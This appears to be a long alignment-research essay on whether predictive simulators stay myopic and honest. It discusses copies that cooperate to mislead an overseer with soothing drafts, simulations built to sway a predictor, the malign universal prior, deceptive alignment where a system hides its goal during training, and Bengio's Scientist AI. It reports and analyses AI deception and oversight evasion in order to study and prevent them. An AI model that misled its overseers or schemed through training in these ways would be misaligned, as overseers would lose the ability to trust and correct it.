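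An agent may even be unsure whether it is real or only part of another agent's calculation. In a further variant, one button ends the run and gives the agent a reward of 1. The other reduces its reward by 1 and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that is sure it is real presses the first button. But its predecessor may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and may allow only a successor that would press the second. Xu adds that the predecessor may not need a simulation, because it could perhaps predict its successor's choice by reasoning alone. A deployed system that thought this way might defer to the values of earlier versions of itself because it believed it would not otherwise exist.

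### What changes for a system that only predicts

These agents all want reward, but whether trained models do is an empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The paper cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned only to run to the right, where the coin always was.

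The simulator's goal is to match what the adviser would write. Suppose his answer, A, is fixed, so that no copy's output can alter it. A copy that outputs x then matches it with probability P(A = x), whatever the other copies do. Each copy therefore does best by giving the most probable answer. This is still true if all the copies decide alike, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

Uncertainty about the episode doesn't affect the simulator's choice of output either, provided that the right answer is the same in every situation it might be in. If it assigns probability p to being in training, its chance of a match is p · P(A = x) + (1 − p) · P(A = x), which equals P(A = x) for any p. A simulator that doesn't know which letter it is predicting has a harder task, but it has no reason to output anything except its best guess. It also wouldn't sacrifice anything to benefit its predecessor,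 since the sacrifice would not improve its own match.

Cooperation can return if predictions affect later answers. Suppose the honest adviser reads a draft every month, and a different copy of the simulator writes each one. A plain draft matches his letter 60% of the time. A soothing draft matches it only 50% of the time, but makes him less likely to check the accounts next month, which raises the next copy's chance of a match by 30 percentage points. Each copy has a 60% chance of a match if they all write plain drafts, but every copy after the first has an 80% chance if they all write soothing ones. A copy that considers only what its own draft causes this month writes a plain one. Superrational copies write soothing drafts and mislead the adviser every month, even though each aims only to match the letter in its own month.

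### Simulations built to sway a predictor

An outsider could also exploit a system's uncertainty about where it is. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, imagined a bad agent that runs 1,000 copies of an LCDT system and rewards them for an output it favours. Suppose each copy receives the same input as the real system. If the system thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, it is 99.9% sure that it is one of the bad agent's copies. If it also seeks reward, it will produce the favoured output even when it is the real system.

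LCDT doesn't prevent this because it cuts only links from the system's output to another agent's decision. The bad agent has already made its decision by setting up the reward. After that, a simple program checks the output and gives the reward if the output is the right one. The program is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the link from the output to the program in place.

The bribe fails against a simulator whose only goal is to match what the real adviser would write, because no reward can make a different answer match his. The bad agent could instead show its copies a false record of what the adviser wrote. This can influence a predictor whose target is whatever it will observe next.

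Suppose the real adviser would write a warning with probability 0.9 and "The reserves are sound" with probability 0.1, but every simulation shows the false sentence as his letter. If the predictor assigns probability w to being in a simulation, its probability for the false sentence is w + 0.1(1 − w), and its probability for the warning is 0.9(1 − w). The false sentence becomes the better guess once w exceeds 4/9. If the predictor gives every copy equal weight, a single simulation is enough, because w is then 1/2.

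It is hard to train a system to aim at one target rather than the other, because a recorded letter is both what the adviser wrote and what the predictor observes next. A system can get the same score by predicting either. Even a simulator that targets the adviser himself has to identify him somehow. If it identifies him only as the source of these letters, and its model of the world places it in a simulation, it may target a simulated adviser instead.

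*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* contains a longer story of this kind. Humanity asks an oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. For each choice, the oracle has to predict how likely the President is to approve of it ten years later. The oracle's only goal is to predict accurately. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

But the oracle reasons that a short simulation containing only an oracle and its observations would take little compute, so there may be millions for every real oracle in this position. The people running them might want to influence real oracles, and could do so by showing a simulated oracle a disapproving President after a war and an approving one after a surrender. The oracle thinks the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators would probably favour the aliens.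 It therefore predicts approval for surrender.

The oracle has no reason to deceive anyone. It reports what it expects to observe, like the umpire who believes a mistaken call, and gains nothing if humans believe it. The humans still lose their territory. This could happen even if nobody ever ran such a simulation, because the oracle only has to think that someone probably did.

The story's author traces the failure to two differences between the oracle and the people who consult it. A simulation can contain the oracle without any people, so the oracle and the humans can reasonably disagree about whether they are in one. When a farmer on a surrendered planet protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle, the oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed.

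The humans also asked for a probability, although they cared about consequences. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one matters a million times as much as each simulated one. The oracle is then 99.9% likely to be in a simulation, yet 99.9% of what is at stake depends on the real decision. Someone who cares about consequences should therefore act almost as if the situation were real. A predictor that satisfies premise 1 cannot make this correction, because its objective gives a match in a simulation the same weight as a match in reality.

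### The universal prior

The oracle story is a simpler version of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. This is an idealised starting point for prediction that includes every computer program that would produce the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight. Christiano argued that this prior may be malign, meaning that some of its influential programs may contain agents that try to manipulate whoever relies on it.

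The shortest program that predicts correctly may do so indirectly, which could make it unsafe. Mark Xu's account of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares this to a programming language that can run programs written in another language. If the shortest program for a task uses the second language, it loses any security properties that only the first language has. Similarly, a program that predicts what a person will type next may simulate the person and their surroundings directly, or it may simulate a different universe whose inhabitants work out what the person will type and supply that answer until they see a reason to give a different one.

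*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls our universe Predictoria and the other one Adversaria. To explain a predictor's observations as real, a program has to specify Predictoria's physics and starting state, and where in it the predictor is. To explain them as simulated, it has to specify Adversaria's physics and starting state, and where in it a simulation is. It doesn't have to describe the simulators separately, because they evolve from Adversaria's starting state. In a reply that the post quotes, Wei Dai suggested that the two descriptions could be about equally long. In that case, a trillion simulations in Adversaria would vastly outweigh the original.

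The number of simulations may matter less than this suggests. It takes about 40 bits to number a trillion simulations, and if a program needs all 40 to pick one out, the extra length cancels the advantage of having so many. The argument therefore works only if the simulations are easier to locate than the real predictor. They might be, since simulators would mostly simulate the viewpoints of important decision makers. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that its observations come from a computer on an inhabited planet rather than from the inside of a star, so it needs extra bits to locate the real predictor. According to the post, the dispute comes down to whether locating the predictor takes more bits than describing Adversaria's physics, which it leaves as an open question.

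Adversaria also has to meet other conditions. It must be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because a very late moment takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to do so, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators who have different goals. The people in Predictoria must be able to work out what these simulators want. Each important moment that passes without interference should make the hypothesis less likely. Wei Dai answered that simulators could keep restarting from the latest real state, so that a long uneventful history would not count against the hypothesis. The post's author thought that a predictor would eventually learn that nobody was going to interfere, but perhaps only after many years.

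The author guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. No computer can use the prior exactly, and the argument may not apply to the approximations that real systems use. One commenter preferred a version limited to programs of finite length and running time. Compared with any efficient predictor within those limits, its total extra error is no more than the length of that predictor's program in bits. Another commenter objected that a program with its own goals could wait and make its errors when they were most useful. For example, a limit of 1,000 bits would allow 100 predictions that each gave the truth a probability of about one in a thousand. One such error in the sentence about the reserves would be enough to ruin the firm.

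This is the most serious of these cases for a pure predictor, because it can arise even if the predictor doesn't want a reward or cooperate with copies. The predictor must still give substantial weight to being in a simulation that someone will alter. The commenter who described the 1,000 copies suggested that some models trained by gradient descent may already have beliefs that avoid the problem.

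### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu thought that most of these problems arise because the agents are "too smart", and proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would meet five demands:

1. It always defects against copies of itself.
2. It tries to cheat on any deal with agents it cannot causally affect, and is unable to bind itself in advance.
3. It never reasons about which of several possible situations it is in, and always thinks it knows who it is.
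4. It never pays to satisfy a predecessor that might be simulating it.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never creates one.

Ordinary causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth demands, and may meet the third. It fails the fifth because a causal agent can foresee that it would earn more in future if it became an agent that cooperates. Hubinger argued that LCDT avoids this failure because an LCDT agent never believes that modifying itself will achieve anything.

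The third demand is the hardest to specify. A commenter pointed out that an agent can be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Ruling this out would require the agent to believe that humans created it and that no other intelligence had arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone could control an AI's beliefs so precisely, and thought that giving an AI a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as aligning it. Xu had suggested having the agent plan with only its most likely model of the world, but this would not help if that model placed the agent in a simulation.

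The commenter who discussed policy-gradient training similarly thought that training might teach systems to defect against copies and refuse to pay predecessors, but would put little or no pressure on their beliefs about being in a simulation. A system that appeases imagined simulators will usually still behave in ways that its training rewards, so there is nothing for training to correct. The commenter also thought the fifth demand would be hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when a system reasons for long enough.

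Xu replied to the first commenter that such an agent might be different rather than stupid, and might see the others as giving up utility for nothing. But Xu admitted that agents willing to cooperate with copies would earn more in the situations these agents actually face. Developers would therefore be asking for a trait that reduces the system's reward.

Commenters also disagree about whether any decision theory can protect a system from its own beliefs. Under the post about Christiano's argument, one proposed that an agent should refuse to do what hostile simulators want, since they would bother to simulate only an agent that gives in. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose anything, and that a malign hypothesis seems to the agent like an ordinary belief about the world. Refusal is even less available to a myopic predictor. If the predictor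 already expects to see the false sentence, refusing means outputting a letter it expects to be wrong, and it places no value on deterring future attempts. A policy of refusal also requires the ability to commit in advance, which Xu's second demand rules out.

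## Whether a system can reason about distant goals without acquiring them

Under Premise 3, a simulator reasons about distant consequences only as a means to a match. The cases so far mostly assumed this, since they were about what could lead a system to deceive when its only goal is a match, a reward or an accurate forecast. But training a real simulator might give it the adviser's distant goals as well as the ability to reason about them.

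### What both sides accept

In the evhub discussion, TekhneMakre read Yudkowsky as proposing a kind of conservation law, in which an AI whose plans would bring about specific, far-reaching results must have reasoned about far-reaching results. Yudkowsky endorsed this wording, and Hubinger agreed with it.

Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, explained why it seems true. A plan that succeeds reliably has to change with the obstacles it meets. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of arriving has to plan to take whichever is open. Likewise, if a simulator's letters would keep the owner's trust all year, whatever she comes to suspect, something in the simulator has to work out which letter answers each suspicion. The exception is a letter it can copy from the records, because the adviser already did that reasoning.

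Yudkowsky's example was the design of a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects would unfold over hours and days. He thought the design work itself was far-sighted, so it didn't matter whether the designing system had short-sighted parts, just as it doesn't matter that transistors contain no model of the future. The commenter johnswentworth restated this as two claims, that the tasks most worth giving to such a system are far-sighted problems and that a myopic solver cannot solve them. Hubinger accepted the first claim but rejected the second. His solver is myopic only in its goals, and it reasons about distant events by deduction, prediction and search, as any other optimiser would.

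### From far-sighted thought to far-sighted values

TekhneMakre doubted that a solver of this kind would keep its short-sighted aim. An imitator of Hubinger, on this view, is myopic only in its training, which rewards it for the task in front of it and for nothing later. TekhneMakre's argument then runs as follows:

1. The imitator's objective and behaviour are both far-sighted. Working out what Hubinger would do requires an understanding of distant consequences, and a competent imitator will hit distant targets as he would.
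2. A system with a far-sighted objective or far-sighted behaviour will, by default, think in a far-sighted way.
3. A system that thinks in a far-sighted way will, by default, come to value particular distant outcomes.
4. A system that values distant outcomes will almost certainly deceive.

Hubinger accepted step 2, saying that any competitive myopic agent would have to fully understand how to do long-term reasoning. He answered the inference from understanding to values with "Agree by default but not by necessity." He was asking what a safe agent could look like, not what training would produce by default.

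The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which TekhneMakre admitted was incomplete. A system that understands distant consequences can certainly pursue distant goals, but TekhneMakre conceded that perhaps an argument was still needed to show that it is also liable to have them.

Hubinger then asked how a model with the goal of imitating him would end up deceiving anyone, given that he would not. TekhneMakre granted that it plausibly wouldn't, provided that the model was really trying only to imitate him, that it did not accidentally pursue something else along the way, and that training did not push it into a hostile state. Hubinger thought that LCDT secured the first two conditions, and he called the third the hardest part of the whole story.

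TekhneMakre still thought that describing a mind as "only trying to imitate" was "barely even logically consistent". Hubinger perfectly imitates himself, and an accurate emulation of his brain might also count as only trying to imitate him. But a system built differently has to organise its thinking and reason about consequences in general, which TekhneMakre regarded as already trying to do something other than imitate.

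This definition seems too strict. A student who does long division to find an average is trying to divide, but she would stop if someone told her the answer. Similarly, a simulator might plan only because planning helps it match the agent it predicts. Vivek Hebbar's *How complex are myopic imitators* offers a more mechanical definition. Suppose a system generates candidate answers, and evaluators inside it choose among them. Hebbar calls an evaluator a decision point if the candidate it selects could become the system's final output. The system is myopic if no decision point chooses by long-term consequences. An evaluator in a model of a human can be as far-sighted as the human without making the system non-myopic, because it only supplies information.

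The definition is harder to apply to the simplest simulator, which runs its model of the adviser and outputs whatever the modelled adviser writes. The adviser's far-sighted evaluator then does select the final output. Hebbar treats such simulators as a separate class and concedes that the definition becomes less clear when information about candidate answers mixes with other information. This lends some support to TekhneMakre's better point, that reasoning about consequences puts a system very close, in the space of possible algorithms, to malign planning. A small change in which evaluator controls the output might be enough to turn one into the other.

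### What a planning component would need

The size of the change depends on what a planning component needs before it can act for itself. Yudkowsky has argued that an imitator able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to a version of this argument in which the component discovers that controlling people would serve its ends.

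They point out that such a component needs a goal, a list of actions and an account of what the actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and reach a bank account. The component returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers are made until something sends the emails. When the simulator predicts the adviser, the goal is to take over the firm, the actions are the letters the adviser could write, and the effects are the owner's likely reactions. To act for itself, the component would need a goal of its own, a list of actions that write values into the simulator's memory, and an account of what those values will cause in the world. Predicting the adviser doesn't require any of these.

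The reply is more convincing about the component than about the running system. If a program sends each predicted letter to the real owner, the whole system carries out the plan, although the plan is still the adviser's. A simulator would also need inputs much closer to the dangerous ones if it had to predict an AI system that acts by writing to computer memory.

Yudkowsky argued earlier that the goal of accuracy could itself lead a predictor to seize resources. A good predictor has to decide what to think about in order to predict accurately, and the part that directs its attention might try to seize resources because they make most goals easier to achieve. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part can model its choices as affecting only a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out, or as also affecting the world outside the computer. Both models fit its experience, provided that no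 unfinished calculation has ever had a visible effect outside, and the first model is much simpler.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a good predictor of people models the Earth, including the computer it runs on, it models only what that computer actually does. An agent that compares options must also model what would follow from the options it rejects, so the dangerous belief is unlikely to arise from the component's own experience. This is less reassuring for a predictor trained on human writing, which contains many descriptions of computers, data centres and AI systems that escape from them.

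### A predictor with a goal of its own

A deceptively aligned predictor would have a goal years away and would predict letters well only so that training leaves it unchanged. It would need a goal that extends past the next training update, some knowledge that it is being trained, the ability to protect the goal by predicting well, and an opportunity to act on the goal later.

*Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how AI systems might become far-sighted, credits Hubinger with an argument for how training could create a distant goal. In his example, a system earns a reward each day for the stamps it collects but wants only blue ones, so it passes up the others and earns less. Training could correct the goal, but it might be easier to make the system care about blue stamps on later days too. The system would then collect every colour during training to keep its goal and pursue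 blue stamps afterwards. Because this would raise its reward immediately, even myopic training would favour the change.

A difficulty is that gradient descent works in small steps, each chosen to improve the score. Xu's button-presser behaves the same way for every γ below one tenth. If the stamp collector also has a threshold, making it slightly more patient doesn't change its behavior or its score, so training won't push it further in that direction. A system whose choices vary smoothly with its patience might improve a little at each step, so this difficulty doesn't prove that training can't make a system more patient.

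Cohen and Hutter raise two further objections in the case of imitators. First, the best-known paper on deceptive alignment draws its examples from reinforcement learning and claims only that the problem could occur. Second, a scheming part of an imitator would exist only because it helped with prediction, and it could do that without believing in a world that continues after the next training update, let alone identifying itself with whatever the network becomes later.

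They also object that the scheming part would have nothing useful to do. A network that imitates a human well must contain some part that works out what the human would do. During training, the schemer only passes this answer on, and they write that "a rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the schemer with something simpler, or reuse its parameters to detect unusual cases. The schemer could hardly prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to pass the answer on, while each update adjusts an enormous number of parameters.

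The argument is harder to make when the same parameters do both jobs. Cohen and Hutter expect the scheming to decay in that case too, just as a network that had learned to identify artists from audio would lose the skill if it were then trained only on images. They don't call the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The argument also has a gap, because a part of the network that never blocks the right answer adds no error. Training may therefore remove that part slowly, unless training strongly favours simple networks or the parameters could be put to better use.

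Hebbar tries to compare the simplicity of the rival systems directly. The analysis assumes that training in effect samples at random from the short programs that fit the data perfectly, favoring shorter ones as the universal prior does. It also assumes that earlier training on general data has taught the network to predict human responses. An imitator then needs only a short instruction to apply this ability to the right person in the right situation.

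Under these assumptions, myopic imitators were usually simpler than the deceptive alternatives. One of the two best simply imitated a human, and sometimes lost because it could not exploit flaws in the training signal. The other predicted the contents of the training set and behaved terribly in some new situations. Hebbar was confident that the assumptions do not hold for the deep-learning systems of the time, and considered the method more valuable than the result.

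The same analysis implies that writing about an algorithm online may make a network more likely to learn it. An algorithm made of four parts that each take 15 bits to name has a length of 60 bits. But if people write about it, the network may learn it as a single concept. Specifying that concept takes only about 40 bits, even if it barely ranks among the trillion most notable things, and saving 20 bits makes the algorithm about a million times more likely. Hebbar worried that describing deceptive algorithms could help produce them, and so moved the detailed comparison to a separate document and disguised the link with a simple cipher.

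Simplicity can also favour far-sighted goals. *Non-myopia stories* points out that "maximise stamps" is shorter than "maximise stamps until 11:59 tonight". This matters more for a simulator that learns to match as many letters as possible than for one whose goal is to match a single letter, because the single-letter goal needs no end date.

There is little experimental evidence on this question. One commenter on *Non-myopia stories* knew of no case of far-sighted behaviour appearing without an outer layer of selection among systems. Another commenter pointed to a learner studied by Krueger and colleagues that sometimes cooperated with its past self without such a layer, but that learner chose actions for reward rather than predicting a fixed record.

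Because Hubinger did not want to rely on simplicity alone, he proposed checking the model while it is still too weak to deceive, confirming that it belongs to a class of agents with no reason to deceive, and then using only training steps that keep it in that class. The checking tools would then never have to examine a system that was already hiding something. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Anthony DiGiovanni asked how this could work as the model becomes more capable. The tools are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, so someone would have to know that each more capable successor wasn't deceptive before using them.

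Harris thought an experiment could settle part of the dispute, if Hubinger was claiming that a myopically trained copy of Bob would not be a far-sighted planner. Yudkowsky had a separate worry about imperfect copies of Bob. As Harris explained it, anyone able to make a copy about as trustworthy as Bob would already have built a general AI, and others would have built one earlier by an easier method. This objection could be right even if far-sighted reasoning never produces far-sighted values.

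### A predictor that adopts the goals it models

The simulator might also acquire the simulated agent's goals. Richard Ngo asked Hubinger why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway. Adopting those goals seemed to Ngo much more natural to learn than the concept of imitation. Hubinger again conceded that imitation training alone would probably produce some substitute goal. He defended myopia as a natural target on the grounds that people already know how to build myopic optimisers if they don't have to be competitive, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimiser that obeys humans at any level of ability.

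Imitating an agent and sharing its goals lead to different outputs when the agent pursues its goals badly. Suppose the adviser overlooks his best move in 5 letters out of 100. A simulator that has learned his habits can predict these letters too, but one that has adopted his goals writes the better letter each time. It therefore mispredicts all five, and these errors give training a signal that can correct it.

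Cohen and Hutter make a similar point against David Krueger's suggestion that an imitator might learn to pursue X optimally because "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that no human has ever ensured an outcome by taking over the world. An imitator that behaved like a human in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would also be a complicated explanation of its data. This defence depends on having records of the agent's mistakes, so it is weaker for HCH, which has left no records.

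Training on a variety of authors also helps keep a simulator from acquiring their goals. A simulator that had acquired the adviser's goal of a takeover would still have to predict the auditor who is trying to stop it. It would either mispredict her letters by promoting the takeover in them, or predict them correctly as a means to the takeover, which would again be deceptive alignment. If the training data contain thousands of authors with conflicting goals, adopting any one author's goal explains little of the data. Goals that nearly all of them share, such as staying alive, would cause fewer wrong predictions and are therefore more likely to survive training.

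Far-sighted goals can also enter through the way people score outputs. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a human judge rates each change to some software by guessing how many users it will attract. The system learns to forecast the number of users and chooses the changes with the highest forecasts. Each episode ends with the judge's rating, yet the system chooses its outputs for results that come much later. A simulator asked to predict the judge's rating would make the same forecast without using it to choose anything. Premise 3 is therefore much less secure for a system trained to win approval than for one trained to predict accurately.

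### A simulated agent that tries to change its simulator

Even if the simulator has no distant goal, a simulated agent might try to use it. Like the imitated process Byrnes imagined, the modelled adviser might work out that he is being simulated and write letters meant to change the simulator in ways that suit him. This would require a model detailed enough for him to reach that conclusion, and a way for his letters to influence training to his advantage.

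The simulated adviser has little influence over training on fixed records. If he writes what the real adviser wrote, training has little to correct, and if he writes something else to make a point, training makes that version of him less likely to appear again. He has more influence if developers later train on the simulator's own outputs, because those include his letters.

In a related story by Gwern Branwen, a model infers that its recent text belongs to the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the text accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that humans wrote the training text, so a model has little reason to infer this unless its prompt sets up such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and a novelist cannot invent a plan that would actually take over the world. This is a good answer for a predictor of human authors, but it doesn't cover a predictor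 that has inferred a real superhuman author, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats as a danger.

Cohen and Hutter also dispute Christiano's argument about beings in other universes who simulate predictors in order to influence them. They argue that a program could leave the beings out and choose directly from the same collection of important, exploitable worlds that the beings would choose from. Both programs need the same extra information to specify which world it is and where the observations come from, so the program without the beings should be shorter. But the program with the beings could still be shorter if it takes fewer bits to describe a simple universe whose inhabitants work out which worlds are important than to describe the collection directly.

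The case for such influence rests on thought experiments and fiction, and it requires more coincidences than a predictor with its own goal does.

### A predictor designed to have no stake

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the separation in premise 3 a design goal. His proposal for a "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (abilities to act in the world). *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, treats each as a matter of degree. The proposed system would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would output only the best available estimates of probabilities.

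In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a semi-formal argument that such a system could predict agents without being an agent itself. They trace unwanted goals to two sources: imitating human writing, which may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and later training, which may reward outputs for their effects on people.

Bengio and colleagues would deal with imitation by rewriting the training data so that most claims appear as things somebody said. The adviser's letter would enter the data as the fact that he wrote, on a certain date, that the reserves were sound. The claim that the reserves are sound would be a separate statement, and the system would have to estimate its probability. The owner could then ask either what the adviser would write or whether the reserves are sound, and get different answers. Bengio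 and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

To deal with effects on people, they would train on a fixed set of data and forbid selecting predictors for what their predictions bring about. Developers could not choose among saved versions of the system by their errors after release, which is how soothing drafts could be favored in the earlier example of copied simulators. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives some independent support for the emphasis on fixed data, since it suggests that a system may need to learn by interacting with the physical world, not just from fixed data, before anyone can establish that it has agency of its own. But that standard is demanding, and a system with a goal copied from human writing could do harm without meeting it.

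Bengio and colleagues express the ban on selecting for effects as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate the corresponding property of a predictor with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step, with odds that depend on the published forecast. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many equally likely alternatives an outcome has.

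Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem bounds the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

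Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would usually require many coordinated errors in judgements about safety. Fifty independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, would all occur with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a system with one hidden goal would make all fifty errors for the same reason, so they would not be independent. The risk would then depend mainly on how common such goals are among the networks that training can reach, which is close to Hebbar's question about simplicity. The theorem allows for this, since a common hidden goal would make R or C larger. They argue that both should be small and suggest ways to test this, but they have not measured R or C.

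They also argue that a hidden planner inside the network would have to appear in the system's explanations for its estimates, or else produce a coordinated pattern of errors that the training objective penalises. They concede that the explanations might omit beliefs the system cannot express in words. They accept that an ideal predictor may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, an honest predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and a separate check would then withhold more of its answers.

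The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of one. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal leaves out the consequences of its own success and would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, while critics doubt that the method would be as reliable in practice and fear it will arrive too late. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once someone connects it to a board. Similarly, guarantees for an agent built from a predictor would have to cover how predictions are turned into actions, as well as the predictions themselves.

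## Language models as a test case

Bengio's predictor is still a proposal, but developers have trained text predictors on a large scale for years. A base model has learned only to continue existing text. If the argument about simulators applies to any existing system, it should apply to base models.

A writer known as janus proposed this view of language models in a September 2022 essay called "Simulators". *Janus Simulators*, a commentary on the essay, describes three AI designs that researchers debated in the 2010s. An agent would pursue a goal without further instruction, a genie would carry out an order and wait for the next, and an oracle would answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. Such a model can write an agent, a genie or an oracle into a text, but it relates to these characters much as the laws of physics relate to the people they govern.

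A base model's training fits premises 1 and 5 fairly well. The model reads an existing passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so training pushes the model towards a faithful distribution. Like the KL score for imitators of HCH, this loss penalises a model only slightly for giving a small probability to lies that real authors never tell.

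The model predicts text, however, and a text may not reveal who wrote it. A base model is therefore usually in the position of the simulator that had to guess whether an honest adviser or a deceiver wrote the letters. Generating text also differs from training. To generate text, other software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. In training, the next token always comes from the original text, whatever the model predicted.

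### Thinking ahead without steering

Like any simulator of far-sighted people, a base model has to think ahead to predict them well. Because of how language models are built, training also rewards them for preparing information before it is needed. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process each token at its own position and use a mechanism called attention to let later positions use the results of earlier ones. If the model mispredicts the fiftieth token, gradient descent adjusts the computation at the position just before it, and also the earlier computations that this position used. Training thus improves the computation at the tenth token partly to help predict the fiftieth. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is"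 and the facts matter only later.

The essay concludes that this training does not make a model value-myopic, since the model may make a slightly worse prediction now to do better over the whole passage. Commenters attributed this trade-off to limited capacity. A model with enough capacity to both make the current prediction and prepare for later ones would not have to sacrifice either.

Preparing for a later token is different from choosing an earlier token that makes the later one easier to predict. In a comment under the essay, Caspar Oesterheld uses a toy model with three parts, f, g₁ and g₂, to separate the two. It receives x and predicts first z₁ and then z₂:

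y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

Let x be the firm's accounts and the adviser's earlier letters, z₁ the opening sentence of his next letter, and z₂ the rest of that letter. The part f turns x into a summary, y. g₁ predicts the opening from this summary, and g₂ predicts the rest from the summary and the opening that the adviser actually wrote. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce errors in predicting the opening, and f and g₂ to reduce errors in predicting the rest.

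Both predictions depend on f, so it has to divide its limited capacity between them. If the opening is easy to predict, f will use most of the summary for the rest of the letter. f therefore corresponds to the early computation in a transformer. But errors in predicting the rest of the letter never affect g₁, so training does not push g₁ towards openings that lead to predictable letters.

Suppose 30% of letters open with "All is well" and always continue in the same way, while 70% open with a warning and continue in one of four equally likely ways. If g₁ gives "All is well" its true probability of 30%, its average loss is about 0.61. If it raises that probability to 60%, its loss rises to about 0.79. The change doesn't reduce g₂'s loss, because g₂ still has to predict the real letters, 70% of which open with a warning. A predictor scored on letters it had written itself could reduce its average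 loss on the rest of the letter from 0.97 to 0.55 by opening 60% of them with "All is well".

g₁ also doesn't learn to hide useful information in its output. Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The task is to predict the tenth, 55, and then the eleventh, 89, and g₂ is too small to work out 89 alone. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, the decimals would give g₂ the ninth number, 34, and g₂ would only have to add 34 and 55. Training doesn't produce this trick, because g₂ receives the true 55 rather than g₁'s output, and because the decimals make g₁'s answer slightly wrong.

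The protection for f depends on this use of the true text. If training gave g₂ the opening that g₁ predicted, and let the resulting errors adjust f, training could reward f for shaping its summary so that g₁ produced an opening helpful to g₂. A base model trained on a fixed collection of human writing does not have this incentive, because its predictions cannot change the next word of a letter that somebody has already written. Premise 2 therefore holds.

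### How far language models plan

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much a model depends on computation it does for later tokens. They compared two explanations for why a model's internal state contains information about text still to come. In "pre-caching", the model computes something only because a later position will need it. In "breadcrumbs", the computation that best serves the present token also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained myopic models by blocking the gradients that run from a later token's error to earlier computations. A myopic model can still read its earlier results, but training never shapes those results for later use.

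The first experiment used an artificial task designed to require pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number, x. With probability p, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers; otherwise, it must repeat the current number. Computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. When p is 0.01, the model never needs about 90% of these sines, but with ordinary training it still learned to compute them in advance. Its error was 0.096 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

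Ordinary text required much less of this. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40, so the myopic one gave the right token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A version that could not use any results from earlier positions did far worse, at 5.33. They also trained a model that took its results for earlier positions from the trained ordinary model, so it could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that computing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the present token by only about 0.02.

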